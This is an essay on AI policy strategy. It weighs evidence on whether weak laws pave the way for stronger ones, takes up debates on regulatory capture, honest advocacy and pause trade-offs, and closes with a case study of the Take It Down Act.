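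In *Bottom-Up Federalism* (2006), Charles Shipan and Craig Volden studied whether smoking restrictions in American cities between 1975 and 2000 made state restrictions more or less likely. States with well-staffed, full-time legislatures and strong health groups were more likely to pass a law after their cities did. In states without them, city laws seemed to relieve the pressure for a state law, which became less likely. This is the most relevant evidence here, and it suggests that a first law helps bring about a second when organised groups push for it.

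Seeing a rule work can also change minds. In 2006, Stockholm ran a seven-month trial of charging drivers to enter the city centre. Jonas Eliasson reports in *The Stockholm Congestion Charges* (2014) that most residents opposed the charge beforehand, but a narrow majority voted to keep it after traffic fell. The city later raised the charge. Rules against AI catastrophes can't easily win support this way, because people don't see the disasters that the rules prevent. Incident reports can at least show people the danger.

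Regulation fatigue, in which people who have accepted one rule lose interest in another, also has some experimental support. In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein asked people whether they would introduce a carbon tax. Fewer chose the tax when they could also enrol households in green electricity by default, a measure that costs little and achieves little. The difference disappeared when the researchers played down the cost of the tax and explained how small the default's effect was. Supporters of a weak AI law can easily apply this finding by saying plainly what the law leaves undone. But people gave these answers in a survey on a single occasion, and the contrast may matter less to voters when the two proposals are years apart.

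### Why cause is hard to establish

Weak laws would often come before strong ones even if they had no effect, because states that are worried about a danger are more likely to pass both. In an invented example, 50 states are worried and 50 are not. Forty of the worried states and 10 of the others pass a weak law. Later, half of the worried states and a tenth of the others pass a strong law, and these shares are the same for states with and without a weak law. Strong laws then follow in 42% of the states with a weak law and 18% of those without, so weak laws appear to more than double the chance of a strong one even though they have no effect in this example.

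Researchers can adjust for public concern when they can measure it, as Shipan and Volden tried to do, but a discovery or scandal can change it within weeks. The ozone hole changed public concern between the treaty's signature and its first review. Another problem is that companies may accept a weak law because they expect a strong one, in which case the strong law in a sense caused the weak one.

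Famous cases are also a biased sample. People remember the Montreal Protocol because it succeeded, and few would study a modest treaty that governments signed and forgot. Comparing places where similar bills narrowly passed with places where they narrowly failed would give better evidence, since chance decides many close votes. Such comparisons need dozens of bills and years of follow-up, and only three states so far have frontier AI laws.

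## Supporting and amending the bill at hand: the case for and against

People who worry about AI disasters have to decide how to respond to current bills long before anyone can tell whether weak AI laws lead to stronger ones. One option is content-focused advocacy, which means trying to improve a particular bill clause by clause instead of arguing for or against regulation as such. Some of its critics take the danger just as seriously but think that much AI regulation would make it worse.

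### Why work on the wording

Some AI bills will pass even if a given group opposes them. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law against sexual images published without consent, passed the House by 409 votes to 2 and the Senate by unanimous consent, according to NAAG's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* (2025). A group can achieve almost nothing by opposing such a bill outright, but it might achieve a good deal by getting a clause changed.

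Suppose a bill has a 90% chance of passing and would do $20 million of net harm a year as drafted. A campaign against it might cut that chance by one percentage point, which is worth $200,000 a year. A campaign to fix its worst clause might have a 10% chance of turning that loss into a gain of $10 million a year, which is worth $2.7 million a year. Even people who dislike the bill would therefore do better by trying to amend it.

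The wording can also decide whether a law survives in court. Minnesota banned "nudification" software, which makes fake nude pictures of real people, and in July 2026 xAI sued to block the ban as unconstitutional. In *nudify*, a series of posts on the blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) thinks that people should shun such software but that the ban is far too broad and probably unconstitutional. If he is right, a narrower ban would have done more against the software than this one.

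Bills can often be improved slightly, as the amendments to SB 1047 showed, although Newsom vetoed that bill anyway. Supporting a modest bill also needn't displace a better one, because often no better one is available, as Salib argued.

Amending a bill can backfire, though, by making it more likely to pass. If a bill would do $20 million of harm a year and has a 50% chance of passing, the expected harm is $10 million a year. An amendment that cuts the harm to $15 million but wins enough votes to raise the chance to 80% increases the expected harm to $12 million. Someone who thinks a bill is harmful and can be defeated should therefore be careful about improving it.

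Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, supports regulating the most advanced AI. But in a comment on the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok's post *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024), he wrote that if he had a megaphone to call for more regulation of AI, he wouldn't use it. He preferred to push for specific rules that were likely to work and unlikely to end up serving the companies.

At a minimum, he proposed two reporting duties for companies. They would tell the public what their internal systems can do, so nobody could secretly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. They would also publish a document saying what goals and limits their systems are supposed to have and why anyone should believe the systems have them, so outsiders could see whether the argument was weak. His most ambitious proposal was a single United Nations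 project in which member countries would vote on each major training run.

California's SB 53 comes close to the minimum, except that only the state receives developers' summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Making a redacted version public is the kind of amendment Kokotajlo's approach favours.

### How a safety rule could raise the risk of extinction

In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn wrote four short stories about AI regulation going wrong. The last column of the table adds a possible remedy for each.

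| What happens in the story | Type of rule | Possible remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A safety researcher suspects that a model has dangerous abilities, but her manager orders her to fix a minor fault in face recognition because the regulator won't approve the model otherwise | Fixed tests that a model must pass before release | Let developers choose their tests and publish their reasons |
| A regulator refuses computing power to a small group doing harmless safety research, but grants it to large AI companies and defence contractors | Permits for large amounts of computing | Exempt research that doesn't create a more capable model |
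| The United States shuts down its AI companies, and within four years researchers in less careful countries have recreated the danger | A national ban | Start the ban only when other leading countries join |
| Licensing puts an end to powerful open models, and three AI companies grow until they dictate policy to the government | Licences above a compute threshold | Require disclosure instead of permission |

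1a3orn predicted that if heavy regulation passed, more than one of these patterns would probably appear, but not all of them, and some of the stories exclude others. None of the current state laws requires a permit or licence, so only the first story bears closely on them. Under these laws, safety staff could still spend months on paperwork for a framework while a more serious problem waits. Some bills that California legislators introduced in December 2026, such as the moratorium in SB 11, come closer to the other stories.

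Better drafting can reduce these dangers but not remove them, because each remedy has its own drawbacks. Letting developers choose their own tests helped make California's frameworks vague, and a ban that takes effect only once every leading country joins may never start.

Safety rules have almost certainly made flying safer, even though aircraft makers also face misdirected paperwork and large ones deal with regulators more easily than newcomers do. But engineers broadly agree on what makes an aircraft safe, while AI researchers disagree about whether the main danger is real. A detailed AI law could entrench a view that most experts abandon two years later. This is a good reason to keep technical detail out of statutes, or to let an agency update it.

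### Whether governments have a reason to get it right

Tabarrok's objection applies to a bill however well it is drafted. He argues that officials and politicians mostly respond to the next election, to rivalry with other countries, and to small organised groups. An extinction would mostly harm people who live abroad or haven't been born, so a government has little reason to prevent one, but it has strong reasons to build military AI. With nuclear technology, governments restricted civilian power stations while racing each other to build weapons.

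Tabarrok adds that even very successful advocacy can end up serving the opposite cause. The environmental movement of the 1970s won the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of projects they approve. He says the law now obstructs the move away from fossil fuels, because oil and gas projects have exemptions that solar and wind farms lack. Proposals to make AI developers get permits resemble that law. He therefore thinks that showing companies have bad incentives isn't enough, and that advocates also need a reason to believe governments will reliably improve those incentives.

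One reader replied that companies care about the next quarter's profit, which is hardly better. Tabarrok answered that markets do give owners a reason to look ahead. A farmer about to retire won't exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm. But farmers protect their soil because they would bear the loss themselves, whereas most victims of an AI disaster would own no shares in the company that caused it.

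The environmental example is also selective, because the same movement won the Clean Air Act of 1970. In *The Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act, 1970 to 1990* (1997), the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the law and related rules brought benefits of about $22 trillion and cost about $0.5 trillion. The agency was judging its own work, but even a tenth of the estimated benefits would exceed the costs.

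Tabarrok wrote in April 2024 that no government would seriously consider regulating misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that its makers didn't intend. He was wrong about California, where the governor's November 2026 recommendations and AB 1 both address AI that improves itself without human input. His prediction that governments would treat AI as a security asset looks more accurate, since the National Security Agency leads the federal testing programme. But governments would pursue military AI with or without a disclosure law, so that pursuit counts against a bill only if the bill gives officials more control over AI or makes them want it more.

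Kokotajlo accepted much of the criticism of governments. He said that regulation often misfires, but that building AGI without any would be even more dangerous, and he compared regulating it to operating on a patient who will probably die otherwise. That argument supports a bill with a reasonable chance of working, and whether a particular bill has that chance depends on its details.

### Regulatory capture and concentrated power

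Regulatory capture usually begins with unequal incentives. Suppose a rule lets one company charge each of 100 million people an extra dollar a year. Few people would attend a hearing over a dollar, but the company could spend almost $100 million a year defending the rule and still profit. It also understands its own technology better than the regulator does, and it can offer the regulator's staff future jobs.

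US aviation provides two examples. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states. From 1950 to 1974 it received 79 applications from companies wanting to start scheduled domestic services, and it approved none. The Board's power to refuse entry caused most of the harm, and Congress eventually abolished the Board. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates safety, let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of those planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Capture made safety regulation worse, but flying remained far safer than it had been decades earlier.

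Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, complained in the same discussion that supporters of rules to prevent extinction had written very little about how capture might increase that risk. Another participant replied that nearly all the policy specialists they knew had thought about it. Ngo didn't dispute that, but said he meant papers, talks or at least blog posts, not brief brainstorming.

He feared in particular that a government that controlled advanced AI might use it to set up a totalitarian state, or might be worse than companies at making AI safe. He therefore thought that people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% might no longer be natural allies of those who put it above 80%.

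People who agree on what a bill would do may still disagree on whether to support it, because they estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe differently. A hypothetical law would cut that risk by a twentieth but add one percentage point to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, which they all consider just as bad. People who put the AI risk at 80% would expect a cut of four points and a net gain of three. People who put it at 10% would expect a cut of only half a point, so for them the law would do more harm than good.

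In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research group fast.ai, warns that if AI does become dangerously powerful, rules on the models themselves could give the few organisations that still have those models overwhelming power over everyone else.

Kokotajlo replied to Ngo that he had called capture the most likely outcome, and that this prospect had made him question whether his work was helping. He said he left OpenAI partly because the rules then under discussion seemed likely to exempt the large companies that most needed restraint. But he supported some kinds of AI regulation because he thought they would make totalitarianism less likely. He asked which rules Ngo had in mind.

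AI rules differ in who gains power from them. A licensing system lets officials choose who may build advanced AI, and a secret testing programme gives them information that voters don't have. A duty to publish test results gives voters, rival companies and other governments the same information as the regulator. Ngo was objecting to the rules that people most worried about extinction think would be enough to prevent it, and a modest disclosure law is not one of those.

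Capture is still a problem for advocates who focus on a bill's content. Kokotajlo conceded that a plain pause is harder for companies to capture than a complicated rule, and bargaining over each clause makes rules complicated. Companies can usually afford more lawyers for this bargaining than campaigners can. For example, industry lobbying helped narrow the definitions in New York City's hiring law. Anyone bargaining over a bill should probably spend more time on its definitions and exemptions than on its stated purpose.

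### Advocacy that never mentions the main danger

In *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, AI safety campaigner Mikhail Samin criticised advocates who fear extinction from AI but give legislators other reasons for the rules they propose, hoping to build influence and bring up extinction later.

His example was a law meant only to stop chatbots from helping with bioweapons or ignoring their safeguards. Companies spend billions and solve both problems. Legislators then consider the matter closed, while the companies train ever more capable systems until one pursues goals of its own and kills everyone. To prevent this, the advocates would have to ask for a stricter law and give a reason they had never mentioned. Legislators might feel deceived, and the companies could say they had done everything the first law required.

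Samin also warned that telling officials how powerful AI could become may make them want it for the army. He added that advocates who describe threats outside their own field, such as cyberattacks, may get the details wrong and lose the trust of anyone who asks an expert. He recommended explaining the risk of extinction honestly and plainly, because politicians and voters are adults who can follow the argument.

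One reader answered that advocates can mention extinction and still ask for modest rules. Another defended imperfect rules with a rough calculation, which assumed an 80% chance that AI advances gradually, with minor disasters as warnings, and a 20% chance that it advances too suddenly for such warnings. If modest rules have a 50% chance of saving us in the gradual case and none in the sudden one, their overall chance is 40%, compared with 5% for a strategy that has a 5% chance in either case.

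Most of the conclusion is already built into the numbers, because Samin doubted that modest rules would work even in the gradual case. The comparison also treats the two strategies as alternatives, although an advocate can pursue both.

After talking to people who work in policy, Samin softened his position. He thought it might be fine to open a meeting with other risks and then bring up extinction, and that with many policymakers it worked better to bring a proposed bill and explain the reasons for it. He later added that his views had changed further and the post no longer fully represented them. But people in Washington had confirmed several of the mishaps he feared, and his point about honesty still seems right. It also fits the carbon tax survey, where being honest about the weaker measure helped maintain support for the stronger one.

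### Whether a weak bill is worth the effort

In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Michael Dickens (2026) wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe. He still welcomes weaker rules because they can expose alarming behaviour before it is too late and give governments the means to monitor AI developers, which a ban would require. He calls whistleblower protection a "free win", though probably a small one. He rates mandatory safety frameworks lower because most leading companies already publish one and may respond to a legal duty by promising less.

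His main reservation is what else advocates could have achieved with the same time. He thinks strong rules are much better and would rather work on those, though he says the arguments for this are far from definitive.

How much a group gives up by supporting a weak bill depends on how much work the support takes. Suppose a group has 1,000 hours. Spending them on a strong bill worth $10 billion would raise its chance of passing by half a percentage point, for an expected gain of $50 million. Spending them on a weak bill worth $100 million would raise its chance by 10 points, for an expected gain of $10 million. The group should therefore spend most of its time on the strong bill. But if a public letter takes 10 hours and raises the weak bill's chance by one point, the expected gain is $1 million, compared with about $500,000 for 10 hours on the strong bill. The group should write the letter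 and then go back to the strong bill.

Dickens similarly argues that voicing support for SB 53 and RAISE crowded out nothing, because they weren't competing with stronger bills. That was not quite true of SB 53, since its passage let Governor Hochul demand that its text replace New York's tougher version. Before endorsing a weak bill, advocates should check whether it could become the upper limit for rules elsewhere.

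### How much a pause would have to reduce the risk

A strong rule, such as a pause on advanced AI, has a much larger downside. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who took part in the discussion of Tabarrok's post, proposed a way to measure it. Before the pandemic, about 0.7% of people died each year. If AI would soon end most deaths from disease and old age, a one-year delay would mean about one more year of those deaths, or roughly 56 million in a world of 8 billion. On those assumptions, a one-year pause is justified only if it cuts the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

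Barnett's figure is slightly too high, because people who die during a pause lose the benefits of AI only if AI would have gone well. Let *p* be the chance that AI kills everyone without the pause and *q* the chance with it. Without the pause, a share *p* of people die. With it, 0.7% die during the year, and then a share *q* of the rest. The pause saves lives if:

*p* − *q* > 0.7% × (1 − *q*)

| Risk without a pause | Cut needed, in percentage points | Share of the risk that the pause must remove |
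| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | Impossible | More than all of it |
| 1% | 0.70 | 70% |
| 10% | 0.63 | 6% |
| 80% | 0.14 | 0.2% |

The result depends on several assumptions, and most of them favour AI. The calculation leaves out people who haven't been born, and counting them would lower the bar enormously, since extinction would prevent their lives and a short delay would not. It assumes that AI would eventually prevent nearly all deaths. If AI prevented only half, the bar would fall by about half. The calculation also counts every death equally, although most people who die in an ordinary year are old and extinction would kill children too. But it leaves out the other benefits of AI, such as higher incomes, and counting those would raise the bar.

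Kokotajlo agreed that 0.7% is the threshold a pause has to clear for someone who mostly cares about people alive today. He guessed that a one-year pause just before companies reach AGI would improve the chance of a good outcome by at least 10 percentage points. He thought the first year of a pause mattered most and would provide about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. Barnett put the total risk at not much above 10%, so on his view hardly any measure could reduce it by that much. He found it plausible that a pause could clear 0.7%, but doubted the explanations he had heard of how it would help. They disagreed about what researchers and governments would do with the extra year, which can't be worked out from mortality figures.

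The same calculation is more favorable to modest laws because they delay AI very little. A disclosure law that postponed life-saving AI by one day would have to cut the risk by only about 0.002 points to make up for the delay.

### Applying the test to the Take It Down Act

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) addresses a harm unrelated to extinction. A short Congressional Research Service report describes the new crimes it creates and the new duties it places on online platforms. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI-generated fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have also had to provide a way to report such images. They must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

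The FTC (2026) enforces the duties on platforms. It opened a website for complaints and wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. It also warned 12 "nudify" services that they appeared to be breaking the law and could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, though these letters were not formal findings, according to the FTC template. In June the Justice Department brought a criminal action over websites that allegedly published AI-generated images, and it seized their domain names (ZwillGen, *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance*, 2026). In September the FTC was still asking victims to report platforms that had missed the 48-hour limit (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). This is more enforcement in a few months than New York City's hiring law received in years, but none of it shows how many images platforms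 removed because of the Act.

#### What would have happened without it

Victims had some protection before the federal law. NAAG notes that all 50 states had some law on intimate images published without consent, and some platforms had been removing such images voluntarily. Meta told Indicator that it had been complying for several months before the deadline (*Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*).

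But voluntary policies didn't always work. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) reports on an experiment that Li Qiwei and colleagues first described in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024). They posted 50 AI-generated nudes on X and reported half as copyright violations and half under X's own policy on nudity without consent. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours and none of the others in over three weeks. Copyright law made it risky for X to ignore a report, but no comparable law backed its nudity policy. The experiment covered only one platform, but it is good evidence that a legal duty can make a large difference to victims.

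#### Wrongful removals

The same pressure can lead platforms to remove lawful pictures. Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies AI-generated abuse images, points out in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* that the Act has no penalty for false requests and gives the person who posted a picture no right of appeal. The Act also protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, as WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026) explains. If a post is worth $1 to a platform, removing it makes financial sense whenever keeping it carries more than about a 1 in 53,000 chance of the maximum penalty.

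ZwillGen adds that the Act doesn't say what makes a request "valid". A request may only need to contain the right information, or the platform may have to judge whether the person consented. With only 48 hours to decide, many platforms will probably remove the content before they've settled that question.

The digital rights group EFF and 11 other organisations warned the Senate that the removal clause covers more kinds of images than the criminal part, and that people could use it against lawful speech. Pfefferkorn thinks that queer and transgender people and sex workers are most at risk, and notes that President Trump vowed to use the law against unflattering posts about himself. ARI, a group that supports AI regulation, argued in its *Memorandum TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) that the law is narrowly tailored and that the images it targets have little value as speech. That is a fair defence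 of punishing people who publish those images, but it doesn't address the removal of lawful pictures after false requests.

Suppose platforms receive 100,000 removal requests a year and grant them all, and half of the genuine requests would have failed without the Act. If 90% are genuine, the Act helps 45,000 victims and causes 10,000 wrongful removals. It then does more harm than good only if the average wrongful removal does more than 4.5 times as much harm as helping a victim does good. If only half are genuine, the Act helps 25,000 victims and causes 50,000 wrongful removals, and the threshold falls to 0.5. A victim usually has far more to lose than someone whose post is removed, so the Act is probably a net gain unless abuse is very common. Nobody outside the platforms can check how common abuse is, because the Act doesn't require platforms to publish figures.

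Three amendments would help: a penalty for knowingly false requests, a right of appeal, and a requirement to publish yearly figures on requests and removals. US copyright law already contains versions of the first two. But Pfefferkorn says Congress ignored warnings about abuse while debating the bill, which counts against the claim that small improvements are usually achievable. Sponsors have little reason to bargain when a bill has almost no opponents. Platforms could offer appeals and publish the figures without waiting for Congress.

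### Rules on lesser harms and the worry about catastrophe

Some writers think that people who fear catastrophe should welcome rules on present harms. *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024) argues that legislators find it easier to amend an existing law than to write a new one, and that testing a model for offensive output can also show how easily people can manipulate it. *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) lists measures that serve both those who fear catastrophe and those focused on present harms, including more technical staff in government, independent audits, public records of incidents and clear liability. It warns that feuding between the two groups lets industry lobbyists dominate the debate.

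The Take It Down Act includes almost none of this. Its platform duties begin after someone publishes an image, and they don't require anyone to test, audit or report on an AI model. The FTC gets some practice in policing deepfakes, but that has little to do with bioweapons or an AI system that escapes control, so the Act does almost nothing to help later laws on catastrophic risks.

The Act leaves states free to regulate frontier developers, and a bill that passes the Senate by unanimous consent takes up hardly any of the Senate's time. Opposing such a law because it doesn't address the greatest danger would leave real victims without its protection and do nothing for safety.

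Someone worried mainly about catastrophe has the same reason to support the Act as anyone else, because it probably helps more people than it harms. They have little reason to spend working hours on it, since their support couldn't have changed a vote of 409 to 2. The removal clause is the exception, at least for those who share Ngo's fear of concentrated power, because a government could use it to suppress criticism. They could sign a letter asking for a way to appeal removals and for penalties for false removal requests, and leave the campaign to groups such as EFF that know the subject better.
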